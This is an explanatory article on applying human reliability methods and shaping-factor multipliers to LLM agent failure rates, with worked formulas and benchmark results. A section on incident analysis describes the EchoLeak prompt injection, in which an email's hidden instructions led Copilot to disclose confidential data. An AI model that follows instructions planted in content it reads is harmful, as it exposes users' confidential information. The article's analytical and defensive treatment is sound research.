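# Operating conditions that make language model agents less reliable, and whether shaping-factor models describe them

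## What is a performance shaping factor, and what would one be for an AI agent?

A language model agent does tasks such as writing software, handling refunds and preparing financial analyses by running a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it stops. How often an agent fails depends partly on its operating conditions, which are features of the task, input or surroundings that can vary while the model stays the same. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants treat comparable conditions, such as too little time or a confusing display, as performance shaping factors, which raise or lower the probability of a mistake. It isn't obvious that this approach suits agents, because it was developed by studying people.

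*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then repeated every task with exactly one input altered, which isolates the effect of conditions fairly cleanly. The altered input was the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work or the description of the tools. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or put in something false. In one task about a company acquisition, the altered notes lacked a single figure that the agent had to ask for, but the correct answer did not change. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 on the clean tasks and 47.0 on the altered ones, pooled over all 12 kinds of alteration. If the scores are read as success rates, its failure rate rose from 12% to 53%.

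Other models' scores fell much less. Claude Opus 5 went from 81.0 to 68.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only from 84.0 to 80.3. With 25 tasks, the scores are imprecise, but the gap between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash is too wide for the small sample to explain.

### How an agent works, and what counts as reliable

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Some authors call it scaffolding. Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in the same harness, Codex CLI, so differences between harnesses cannot explain their results.

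*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop. The harness gives the model the dialogue so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments. The harness executes the call, for instance by changing a hotel booking in a database, and adds the result to the text. Each message or tool call is a step. The text the model is given at each step is its context, and context length is the number of tokens in that text, where tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

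The agent sees the database only through its context. If the context contains an outdated policy document, the agent will probably act on it. Xu and colleagues reviewed 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean version, and found that the agent rarely questioned the altered input.

Reliability is the probability of success under stated conditions. The conditions matter because V4-Flash's reliability on clean tasks is very different from its reliability on altered tasks. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. For jobs like customer service, where the same request recurs, *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. If an agent succeeds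 in c of n trials on a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible selections of k trials that contain only successes. With 15 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 105/190, or about 0.55.

Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of runs (pass@1) and completed 47.53% of tasks on all 20 runs (pass^20). Kimi-K3 had a larger gap between the two, at 57.37% and 17.60%. Claude's failures cluster in particular tasks, so something about those tasks seems to matter. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success, Claude would have completed only about three tasks in ten thousand on all 20 runs. On the tasks it did not complete every time, it averaged about 36%.

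Comparing an agent's success rates across domains does not show which condition makes it less reliable. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of runs on retail tasks and 49.95% on hotel and travel bookings. The booking tasks come with a policy of 3,684 words, compared with 945 for retail, and need 8.8 actions on average, compared with 4.4. The longer policy, the extra actions or some other feature of bookings might explain the lower success rate. Altering one input at a time would help separate these possible causes.

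### The idea from nuclear plants

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces human reliability analysis to 1962, when Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium. Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain then adapted the method to nuclear power for WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor risk. A full handbook followed in 1983, four years after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

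A risk model of a plant breaks an accident down into events, each of which can go well or badly. Engineers can usually use engineering knowledge to work out how likely a pump is to fail, but if an operator has to start the pump by hand, they also need a human error probability. The purpose of human reliability analysis is to estimate that probability. Severe accidents are rare, so there is little data on how operators behave in them. Analysts therefore start from a general figure for the type of task and adjust it for the circumstances.

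A performance shaping factor is an operating condition that a reliability model treats as changing the probability of error. The model starts from the nominal error probability, which is the probability of error for a type of task under reference conditions, before the analyst applies any factor. Each factor has a multiplier, the number by which it scales this probability. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* (Boring, 2010) explains that a multiplier above 1 raises the probability of error, one below 1 lowers it, and one of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. For example, a nominal probability of 0.01 and a multiplier of 5 give 0.05. Boring puts the nominal probability for skilled actions at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Methods differ in which numbers they use and how they combine them.

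The same calculation works for the agents in the opening example. With the clean tasks as reference conditions, an altered input has a multiplier of about 4.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.53 divided by 0.12) and about 1.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is a little awkward that two models from one company need quite different multipliers, because a table of multipliers for human operators assumes that trained people respond to a condition in broadly similar ways.

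Multiplying a probability can also push it above 1. An agent that already fails 30% of the time, for example, cannot fail 4.4 times as often. Odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of success, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. A failure probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. For long tasks, the hazard is often more convenient. It is the probability of failing at the next step, or in the next unit of task time, given no failure so far. If 100 runs reach their tenth step without a failure and 3 of them fail there, the hazard at that step is 0.03.

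### Matching human factors to agent conditions

Human reliability analysts have no agreed list of factors. Boring found some methods with a single factor and others with 50 or more. The seven in the table below come from SPAR-H, a method widely used in the US nuclear industry, but the table lists fatigue in place of SPAR-H's broader "fitness for duty". It omits SPAR-H's eighth factor, work processes, which covers crews and organisations. The agent column gives one reasonable way to match the factors to agents, and others are possible. The last column is based on whether the same repair would help both the person and the agent.

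| Human factor | Nearest condition for an agent | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | A cap on time, tokens or steps | A mechanism, if the harness enforces the cap |
| Complexity | More dependent steps, rules or goals | A mechanism, in part |
| Procedures | Policies, skill files and other written instructions | A mechanism |
| Training and experience | How well training covered this kind of task | A mechanism, in part |
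| Interface quality | Tool names, descriptions, returned data and error messages | A mechanism |
| Stress | Urgent or threatening wording | A name |
| Fatigue | A long session that fills the context | A name |

Procedures and interface quality are the human performance shaping factors that best match conditions for agents. Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over the five models with detailed results, altered procedures hurt performance on APEX-Agents more than any other altered input. On Toolathlon, their other benchmark, altered user requests hurt performance most. Among changes to tools, rewriting a description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent. An operator whose gauge shows a plausible but wrong pressure faces much the same problem. The fix is also similar,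 which is to correct the description or the gauge.

Time and complexity carry over from people to agents less directly. A cap that stops the work early hurts both, but a deadline that the user only mentions is, for the agent, more text in the context. More dependent steps give both more chances to go wrong, but there is no reason to expect the same steps to be hard for people and models.

A model's training is not an operating condition by the definition above, because its parameters normally stay fixed from one run to the next, whereas a person gains experience on the job. How far the job differs from the training data can vary, and the machine learning literature calls this difference distribution shift. An agent can carry something like experience from job to job if the harness saves notes, but those notes reach the model as context.

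Stress and fatigue in human operators have little in common with their agent counterparts. Stress in an operator is a bodily response. Urgent wording may well change what a model writes, but it does so as text, so remedies that calm the body don't apply. An agent can make more mistakes towards the end of a long session, much as an operator can towards the end of a long shift, but it doesn't need sleep to recover because the harness can start a new session with an empty context.

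Some factors apply only to people or only to agents. CREAM, another method for human error, includes time of day, because people work worse at some hours than at others. The hour doesn't affect a model, though the services it depends on may be busier at noon, which belongs under tools. None of the lists that Boring compares has an entry for the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A long job fills it up until the harness has to drop or condense earlier material. The lists also have no entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to read and follow.

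The factors overlap even in people. Boring found a correlation of 0.67 between available time and stress in diagnosis tasks, using SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports from US plants. An analyst who applies a multiplier for each factor may therefore count some of the same harm twice. The same mistake could easily occur with agents, since a longer task usually also means a longer context.

### Who has carried these ideas over to agents

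Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, made the most direct transfer. They wanted to explain incidents, meaning events in which the use of an agent causes harm, and they drew on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow an accident back from the pilot's action to the conditions and the organisation behind it. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

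- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, human feedback, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding code.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. They come last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor give rise to them.

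The contextual factors are close to a list of operating conditions. Ezell and colleagues include vague or conflicting instructions, limits on time and tokens, malfunctioning tools, and false or outdated information. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but it falls back on generic advice when a rate limit blocks further requests to the order system.

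They also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious text, which is a system factor, and the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is less certain, because public information does not show whether the model mistook the hidden command for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

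Ezell and colleagues note that "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind, but their categories resemble those already used for human operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method IDHEAS-ECA models an operator's action through detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. All but the last are nearly the same as the functions in the agent framework. The NRC method also calculates a probability of error, while the agent framework contains no probabilities. The framework can therefore help an investigator work out why an agent went wrong on a particular day, but a company cannot use it to estimate how much more often its agent will fail when instructions are vague.

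Others have proposed the quantitative part but have not supplied the numbers. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, suggest using failure rates, mean time between failures and human reliability analysis for AI systems, and test their framework on status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status data mostly record whether a service is up, so an agent that refunds the wrong customer would not appear as an outage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that established engineering methods still apply, but that stress, repair and exposure need new definitions for AI components. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from a Princeton group, concentrates on measuring agents directly.

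Specialists in human reliability have mostly examined how AI affects people's performance, rather than what affects the AI's own. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI that assists an operator, and so treat it as one of the operator's conditions, for example as part of the interface. They point out that nobody set the existing values with AI in mind, and say that new task types and factors would be ideal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also applies human factors to the person, borrowing the ideas of mode error and automation surprise, which describe someone losing track of what an automated system is doing.

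A larger literature that sounds similar uses AI to help analyse human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers such work, including methods that update an operator's error probability as the workload changes. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) uses language models to simulate operators, because there are too few real operators to provide the data. This work still aims to estimate the error rate of a person.

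As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a table of multipliers for agents. The closest work classifies failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 1,196 failure episodes from the software site GitHub by type, workflow stage and the capability involved. But calculating a multiplier also requires the number of runs that succeeded under the same conditions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses intervals in place of single failure probabilities, because a standard method of building fault trees takes each component's probability from a data sheet, and agents don't have data sheets.

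The tables for human operators did not rest entirely on measurement either. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the method's developers used expert judgment where they could not readily derive a value from Swain's technique or other sources. Researchers have less need to rely on judgment for agents, because they can reset a task and rerun it under different conditions. Li and colleagues, for example, ran 507 tasks 20 times each, for a total of 10,140 runs per model, which is more trials than a plant could run to test an operator in emergencies.

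## How do human reliability methods turn conditions into error probabilities?

An analyst who has a nominal error probability and a multiplier for each adverse condition still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault. The nominal probability of error is 0.01, and three adverse conditions have multipliers of 10, 2 and 5. Three rules from the human reliability literature give error probabilities of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.15, so the choice of rule can change the prediction from certain failure to probable success.

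### Methods that multiply

Most methods multiply, largely because THERP did. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed the main methods for the NRC and concluded that multiplication was mostly a matter of historical convention. The formula is

HEP = p × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

where HEP is the human error probability, p is the nominal error probability, n is the number of factors and each m is the multiplier for one factor. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* supplies estimated error probabilities for this kind of calculation. THERP has a separate formula for cases in which one error makes the next more likely.

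SPAR-H applies the same formula to eight factors. The analyst makes separate estimates for a wrong diagnosis, starting from a probability of 0.01, and for a slip in carrying out the action, starting from 0.001. Each factor has a few levels, each with its own multiplier. For diagnosis, barely adequate time has a multiplier of 10, extra time 0.1 and expansive time 0.01. A missing procedure has a multiplier of 50, an incomplete one 20 and a poor one 5. Inadequate time sets the probability of failure to 1, whatever the other factors are.

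Many of these multipliers are ratios between entries in THERP's tables. SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time is based on THERP's 20-minute entry. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, argue that the ten-minute entry fits better, and add that Boring and Blackman, who documented the origins of the multipliers, gave no reason for leaving it out. That entry gives a probability of 0.5 for failing to diagnose an event within about ten minutes of an alarm, which is 50 times SPAR-H's nominal value. Using 50 instead of 10 in the opening example would raise the product from 1 to 5, which is too large to be a probability.

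SPAR-H has a correction for this problem. If M is the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is

HEP = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

In the example, M is 100 and the formula gives 1/1.99, or about 0.50. The worksheets in the method's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, call for this correction whenever three or more factors are adverse. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) instead applies it when the uncorrected result exceeds 1. The example has three adverse factors and an uncorrected result of exactly 1.00, so the manual gives 0.50 and the later guidance, read strictly, gives 1.00.

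HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, also multiplies, but the analyst first scales each multiplier by how far the condition applies:

HEP = p × [(m₁ − 1)q₁ + 1] × … × [(mₙ − 1)qₙ + 1]

Here p depends on which of nine generic task types the job belongs to, and q is the assessed proportion of effect, a number from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 when q is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals the full multiplier when q is 1. For example, a q of 0.3 reduces a multiplier of 10 to 3.7.

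The choice of q strongly affects the error probability. If the analyst in the opening example had set q to 0.5 for each condition, the multipliers would shrink to 5.5, 1.5 and 3, and the error probability would be 0.25 rather than 1.00. It is also unclear what q measures. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) treats it as the proportion of the condition that is present during the task, while Baweja and colleagues describe it as roughly the likelihood that the condition exists. The arithmetic is the same either way, since the bracket is an average of m and 1 with weights q and 1 − q. But a 30% chance of severe time pressure differs from mild time pressure on every occasion.

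HEART's multipliers have been checked more than most. Bell and Williams drew on a search of about 25,000 papers and other sources, which found 180 papers with usable error data from large enough samples. They kept 32 of the original 38 conditions unchanged, raised the multipliers of the other six and added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Unfamiliarity with a task still has the largest multiplier, at 17. They propose a multiplier of 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, compounded, so two days without sleep would give 1.44.

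These values give the effect of changing one condition, but not the combined effect of changing several. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight specialists, one of whom defended multiplying the effects in HEART as simple and intuitive. Another, who discussed a nuclear version of HEART called NARA, said that multiplication was the traditional method and that analysts prefer its conservative results, which err towards predicting more failures. These are practical reasons for multiplying, but they give little reason to think the estimates are accurate.

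### Allowing conditions to affect one another

The formulas above give a condition the same multiplier regardless of the other conditions, but in Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), a condition's effect can depend on the others. CREAM uses nine "common performance conditions", including available time, working conditions and the number of simultaneous goals. For each, the analyst decides whether it improves performance, reduces it or makes no significant difference.

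Some of these judgments depend on others. The rating for working conditions, for example, depends on five other conditions, including time of day and the quality of the interface. If at least four of the five affect performance in the same direction, the analyst may have to adjust the rating for working conditions to match.

The analyst next counts how many conditions improve performance and how many reduce it, and looks up the counts in a table. The table gives one of four control modes, which describe how much command people have over what they are doing:

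- In strategic control, they plan ahead and consider wider goals.
- In tactical control, they mostly follow known procedures.
- In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever stands out at the time.
- In scrambled control, their choice of action is close to random.

The adjusted probability of the relevant cognitive failure is p × w(c), where p is its nominal probability and w(c) is the weight for control mode c. One more adverse condition may leave the mode unchanged or move the operator from tactical to opportunistic control, depending on how many are already present. The effect of a condition therefore depends on the others. None of the formulas that multiply together a factor for each condition can represent this.

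CREAM also has a more detailed version in which each condition has a weight for each of 13 types of cognitive failure. The analyst multiplies the weights, adds up the failure probabilities that apply and caps the total at 1. Although CREAM emphasizes coupling, this version ends with much the same calculation as SPAR-H.

Conditions can be related because they occur together, as short time and stress often do, or because one changes how much harm another does. Baweja and colleagues confuse the two when they suggest that multiplication might be appropriate because factors are interrelated. Two conditions could always occur together and still have effects that add. Overlap between factors can still lead to double counting. Laumann and Rasmussen point out that SPAR-H covers missing procedures under one factor, with a multiplier of 50, and unused procedures under another, with a multiplier of 5.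 An operator with no procedure isn't using one, so an analyst could apply either multiplier or both.

### Methods that add

The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM) starts from a weighted sum. Experts give each factor a weight w for its importance to the task and a rating r, from 0 to 100, for how good the factor is in the plant in question. The weights add up to 1. The success likelihood index is

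SLI = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

*SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) gives the example of an operator who must respond to the failure of an emergency pump. Quality of information has a weight of 0.50 and a rating of 70, training has 0.25 and 20, available time has 0.15 and 10, and procedures have 0.10 and 50. Multiplying each weight by its rating and adding the results gives an index of 35 + 5 + 1.5 + 5 = 46.5.

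To turn this into a probability, the analyst needs at least two tasks with known error rates. Baweja and colleagues give the conversion as

log HEP = a × SLI + b

where the known tasks fix the constants a and b. They call SLIM additive, and the index certainly is. But adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying on the original one. If two changes in conditions each lower the index enough to double the error probability, together they quadruple it.

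In their worked example, Embrey and colleagues set the logarithm of the success probability, rather than the error probability (HEP), equal to a × SLI + b. Their two known tasks have an index of 80 with an error probability of 0.001, and an index of 20 with 0.01. For the pump task, their equation gives an error probability of 0.006, whereas the version with log HEP gives 0.0036. When errors are rare, the logarithm of the success probability is almost proportional to the error probability, so in the 1984 equation the effects on error probability add.

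The 1984 report does not settle which is right, because its experiment compared the index with the logarithm of the error probability. Eight judges assessed 21 tasks with known error rates. The correlation was −0.47 with the judges' weights and −0.60 with equal weights, so the judges' weights did not help. Embrey and colleagues suspected that they had grouped the tasks badly, since the judges weighted the factors once for each broad group of tasks rather than separately for each task.

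IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method that models an action through functions such as detection and understanding, combines addition with multiplication. Three factors are "base" factors: the availability and reliability of information, the complexity of the task and the familiarity of the scenario. Problems with these have error probabilities of their own. Up to 17 other factors are modifiers, which have weights. For each type of cognitive failure, the formula is

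HEP = [1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_N)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + … + (W_K − 1)] / R

Each P is the error probability for one base problem, and N is the number of base problems. Each W is the weight of one modifier, and K is the number of modifiers. R is a recovery factor, which lowers the result if people have a chance to notice and correct the error.

The first bracket is a probabilistic sum, the chance that at least one of several independent problems causes an error. For base probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.0298. The ordinary sum is 0.03 because it double-counts the cases in which both problems cause an error. The second bracket adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1. A weight of 5 adds four times the base probability, whether or not other modifiers are present. A second probabilistic sum then combines the different types of cognitive failure.

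### The same conditions under three rules

In SPAR-H terms, the opening example's multipliers of 10, 2 and 5 could stand for barely adequate time, a moderately complex task and a poor procedure. Plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 100 = 1.00, and SPAR-H's correction reduces this to 0.50. IDHEAS-style addition, with the same numbers as weights and no recovery, gives 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 1 + 4) = 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for a rarer error and a more common one.

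| Nominal probability | Plain multiplication | SPAR-H correction | IDHEAS-style addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

When the error is rare, the correction hardly matters, but multiplying and adding give results that differ by a factor of more than six. Plain multiplication gives a probability above 1 when the error is common, and addition may too. The comparison is slightly unfair to IDHEAS-ECA, because its developers chose its weights for use in a sum. An analyst should not put multipliers from one method into another method's formula.

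### Why the results can exceed 1

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a multiplier of 10 can only be correct when the starting probability is 0.1 or less. Each adverse condition raises the starting probability for the next, so a multiplier that is reasonable for a single condition may push the probability above 1 when it is applied third or fourth. A study in which errors rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 supports a multiplier of 10 at that level, but it provides very little evidence about a task that people already get wrong a fifth of the time.

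The specialist interviewed about HEART was not worried by results above 1, because they generally indicate a serious problem that needs attention anyway. That is reasonable if the aim is to find and fix the worst conditions in a plant, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs a probability for a risk model. CREAM cuts the result off at 1, which yields a valid probability but makes a product of 1.2 indistinguishable from a product of 12.

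Adding the modifiers does not remove the problem. Baweja and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested IDHEAS-ECA on deliberately severe scenarios. For each type of cognitive failure, they took the three modifiers with the largest weights and varied the base probability, which gave 3,671 scenarios per type.

| Type of cognitive failure | Scenarios with a result above 1 | Highest result |
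|---|---|---|
| Team coordination | 1.96% | 1.80 |
| Detection | 19.86% | 18.74 |
| Execution | 28.44% | 19.92 |
| Decision-making | 80.20% | 26.11 |
| Understanding | 85.89% | 47.96 |

The test used the worst modifiers available, so these percentages don't estimate how often real analyses go wrong. Three modifiers is still a realistic number, because analysts typically pick two or three factors for a task. Baweja and colleagues recommend passing the results through an S-shaped transformation, which flattens out as it approaches 1. They want it to preserve the scenarios' order of severity and to leave the base probability unchanged when there are no modifiers.

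Multiplying several favourable factors can also give a probability so low that an error looks almost impossible. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum probability of 0.00001 for any single error. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an estimate much lower than that would leave out the chance that the operator collapses.

### SPAR-H's correction multiplies the odds

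SPAR-H's correction looks like an arbitrary fix, but it has a simple interpretation. Start with the corrected probability of error:

HEP = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

The probability of success is 1 minus this. Over the same denominator, the numerator is p(M − 1) + 1 − pM, which simplifies to 1 − p:

1 − HEP = (1 − p) / (p(M − 1) + 1)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the odds of error:

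HEP / (1 − HEP) = M × p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is M times the nominal odds, so the correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds by each factor's multiplier and converting the result back to a probability. In the example, the nominal odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 1.01, which correspond to a probability of 0.50. The probability stays below 1 however large M becomes.

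Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(odds of error) = log(nominal odds) + log m₁ + log m₂ + … + log mₙ

This is a logistic model, a standard model for outcomes that are either success or failure. A researcher who has a record of each trial's conditions and outcome can estimate all the multipliers at once with ordinary logistic regression. For a given nominal probability, the curve of HEP against log M is also S-shaped, and HEP equals the nominal probability when M is 1. The model therefore comes close to what Baweja and colleagues asked for, although it can change the order of scenarios that start from different base probabilities.

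Using the correction only some of the time can lower the estimated error probability when conditions get worse. Under the 2012 guidance, a diagnosis with multipliers whose product is 80 has an error probability of 0.80, with no correction applied. If conditions get worse and the product rises to 125, the uncorrected result is 1.25, so the analyst applies the correction and the estimate falls to 0.56. Using the correction every time would give 0.45 and 0.56, so the estimate would rise as conditions got worse. However, the multipliers would then apply to the odds, so a multiplier of 10 would raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.092 instead of 0.10.

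For rare errors in a nuclear plant, this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the multipliers, but AI agents fail much more often. The altered inputs multiplied DeepSeek-V4-Flash's probability of failure by 4.4, to 0.53, and its odds of failure by 8.3. If a second condition had the same effect, multiplying the probabilities would give an impossible failure probability of 2.3, while multiplying the odds would give a probability of 0.90.

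The choice of scale also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose people get a task wrong 1% of the time under reference conditions, 10% of the time when they are rushed and 5% of the time with a poor procedure. Without an interaction, the error rate under both conditions would be 50% if their effects multiply the probability, 37% if they multiply the odds and 14% if they add to the probability. A measured rate of 37% would therefore show no interaction on the odds scale, but it would be lower than expected if the effects multiply the probability and higher than expected if they add to it.

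## Do the effects of conditions multiply in people?

Most experiments that have tested this suggest that the effects usually do not multiply. People under two adverse conditions at once tend to make about as many errors as the sum of the separate effects predicts, which is fewer than the product predicts. There are important exceptions, though, and most of the experiments combine only two conditions, each with a fairly small effect on its own.

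### Why developers chose multiplication

Baweja and colleagues asked the eight specialists they interviewed why their methods combine factors as they do. Most had no strong view on whether effects add or multiply and had followed convention. The SPAR-H interviewees conceded that multiplying them has no clear mathematical justification, but saw an advantage in letting a good condition offset a bad one.

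The HEART interviewee knew of no consistent evidence that conditions do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. This is an odd view for someone defending HEART, because its formula predicts such an excess. With full-strength multipliers of 10 and 5, HEART gives 50 times the nominal error probability, while adding the two separate increases to the nominal probability gives 14 times.

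The NARA interviewee disagreed, having seen data in which several factors together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the NARA team looked for a general pattern, using limited data and sessions with experts, and found nothing robust. A combined effect can also exceed the sum and still be well below the product, so what the interviewee saw is not really evidence that the effects multiply.

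Another expert, speaking about methods in general, described one built for a utility that gave two or three factors "veto power". If one of them was present, the others did not matter, an effect that neither adding nor multiplying ordinary multipliers produces. The expert's tentative example was an operator facing a situation for which there is no procedure. SPAR-H treats inadequate time as this kind of factor, and several interviewees agreed that a lack of time can overwhelm everything else.

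### Experiments that combine conditions

Baweja and colleagues cite two reviews that address the question directly: Liu and Liu's *Combined Effect of Multiple Performance Shaping Factors on Human Reliability* (2020) and a 2015 conference paper by Jing Xing and colleagues. Liu and Liu took human error data from 31 papers and compared the measured effect of several factors together with the predictions from multiplying and from adding their separate effects. According to NRC staff in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the median prediction from multiplication was higher than the median measured effect, while the median prediction from addition did not differ significantly from it.

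Liu and Liu concluded that addition is the better model. Their result shows that multiplication tends to overestimate, but it doesn't show that addition works in each case. The medians could match even if addition were much too high for half the combinations and much too low for the other half.

Xing was also one of the developers of IDHEAS-G, for which the NRC staff identified more than 200 papers that varied two or more factors separately and together. In most of the data they examined, the sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect. When the separate effects were large, the combined effect tended to be smaller than the sum. The staff also fitted both addition and multiplication to a sample of 23 data points. Addition gave a rough estimate overall, but multiplication fitted better where the separate effects were small. The staff were developing a method that adds its modifiers,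 so they had some stake in the answer. However, their formula lets an analyst include an extra interaction factor if data support it.

Small effects are a poor test of the two rules. For two conditions with multipliers m₁ and m₂, the product exceeds the additive result by

m₁m₂ − (m₁ + m₂ − 1) = (m₁ − 1)(m₂ − 1)

Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 combine to 3 if the effects multiply and 2.5 if the increases add, and it takes a lot of data to tell these apart. Multipliers of 10 and 5 combine to 50 under the first rule and 14 under the second. The NRC staff found that most experiments show modest effects, not changes by orders of magnitude. In one driving simulator, for example, phone calls raised the rate of failing to avoid a collision from 7% to 22%. In another experiment, stress raised students' error rate on decision problems from 5% to 9%. Nuclear analysts use larger multipliers on much rarer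 errors, where there is little evidence for either rule.

Some of the studies that the NRC staff cite for addition are less relevant than they appear. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018) pooled 55 reports on ability and motivation at work. The separate effects accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance and the interaction for about 9%. The interaction's small share is weak evidence against multiplication. If performance were exactly ability times motivation, with the two unrelated and each having a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, the interaction would account for only about 4% of the variance. Stronger evidence is that the interactions they found did not consistently take the predicted form, in which ability matters more when motivation is high. Ability and motivation are also traits of a worker, so it is doubtful that they show how conditions such as a confusing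 alarm display and short time combine.

Studies of physical conditions address this question more directly. Grether (1970) reviewed work on noise, temperature, lack of sleep and other stresses, and found that their combined effects were no greater than the sum of their single effects. Murray and McCally (1973) thought that the effects of stressors of about equal strength were most likely to add up if the stressors acted through separate mechanisms. When one stressor was much more severe, the weaker one tended to make no detectable difference. Hancock and Pierce (1985) found little sign of interaction between heat and noise at levels common in industry, but warned that the data were limited and the methods often inadequate.

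### Reading a dial in dim light

One experiment shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of baseline. Pilots with extensive centrifuge experience read aircraft dials while the experimenters varied the brightness of the dials and the acceleration. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* gives the error rate for every combination. The first three columns below give the brightness, in candelas per square metre, and the share of dials that the pilots misread.

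| Brightness | Errors at 2G | Errors at 4G | Addition predicts | Multiplication predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7% | 7% | | |
| 15 | 7% | 15% | | |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 43% |
| 0.015 | 50% | 63% | 58% | 107% |

Going from 2G to 4G made no difference to errors on the brightest dials, but raised them from 20% to 45% at a brightness of 0.15. An analyst who used the brightest dials as the reference would give the extra acceleration a multiplier of 1, and both rules would then wrongly predict that it does no harm on dim dials.

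The last two columns use a brightness of 15 as the reference instead. At that brightness, 4G added 8 percentage points to the error rate, or multiplied it by about 2.1. Multiplying the effects predicts error rates within about two points of the measured ones at brightnesses of 1.5 and 0.15, while adding them predicts a rate 17 points too low at 0.15. On the dimmest dials, adding is closer, and multiplying predicts an error rate above 100%. The experiment could therefore support either rule or neither.

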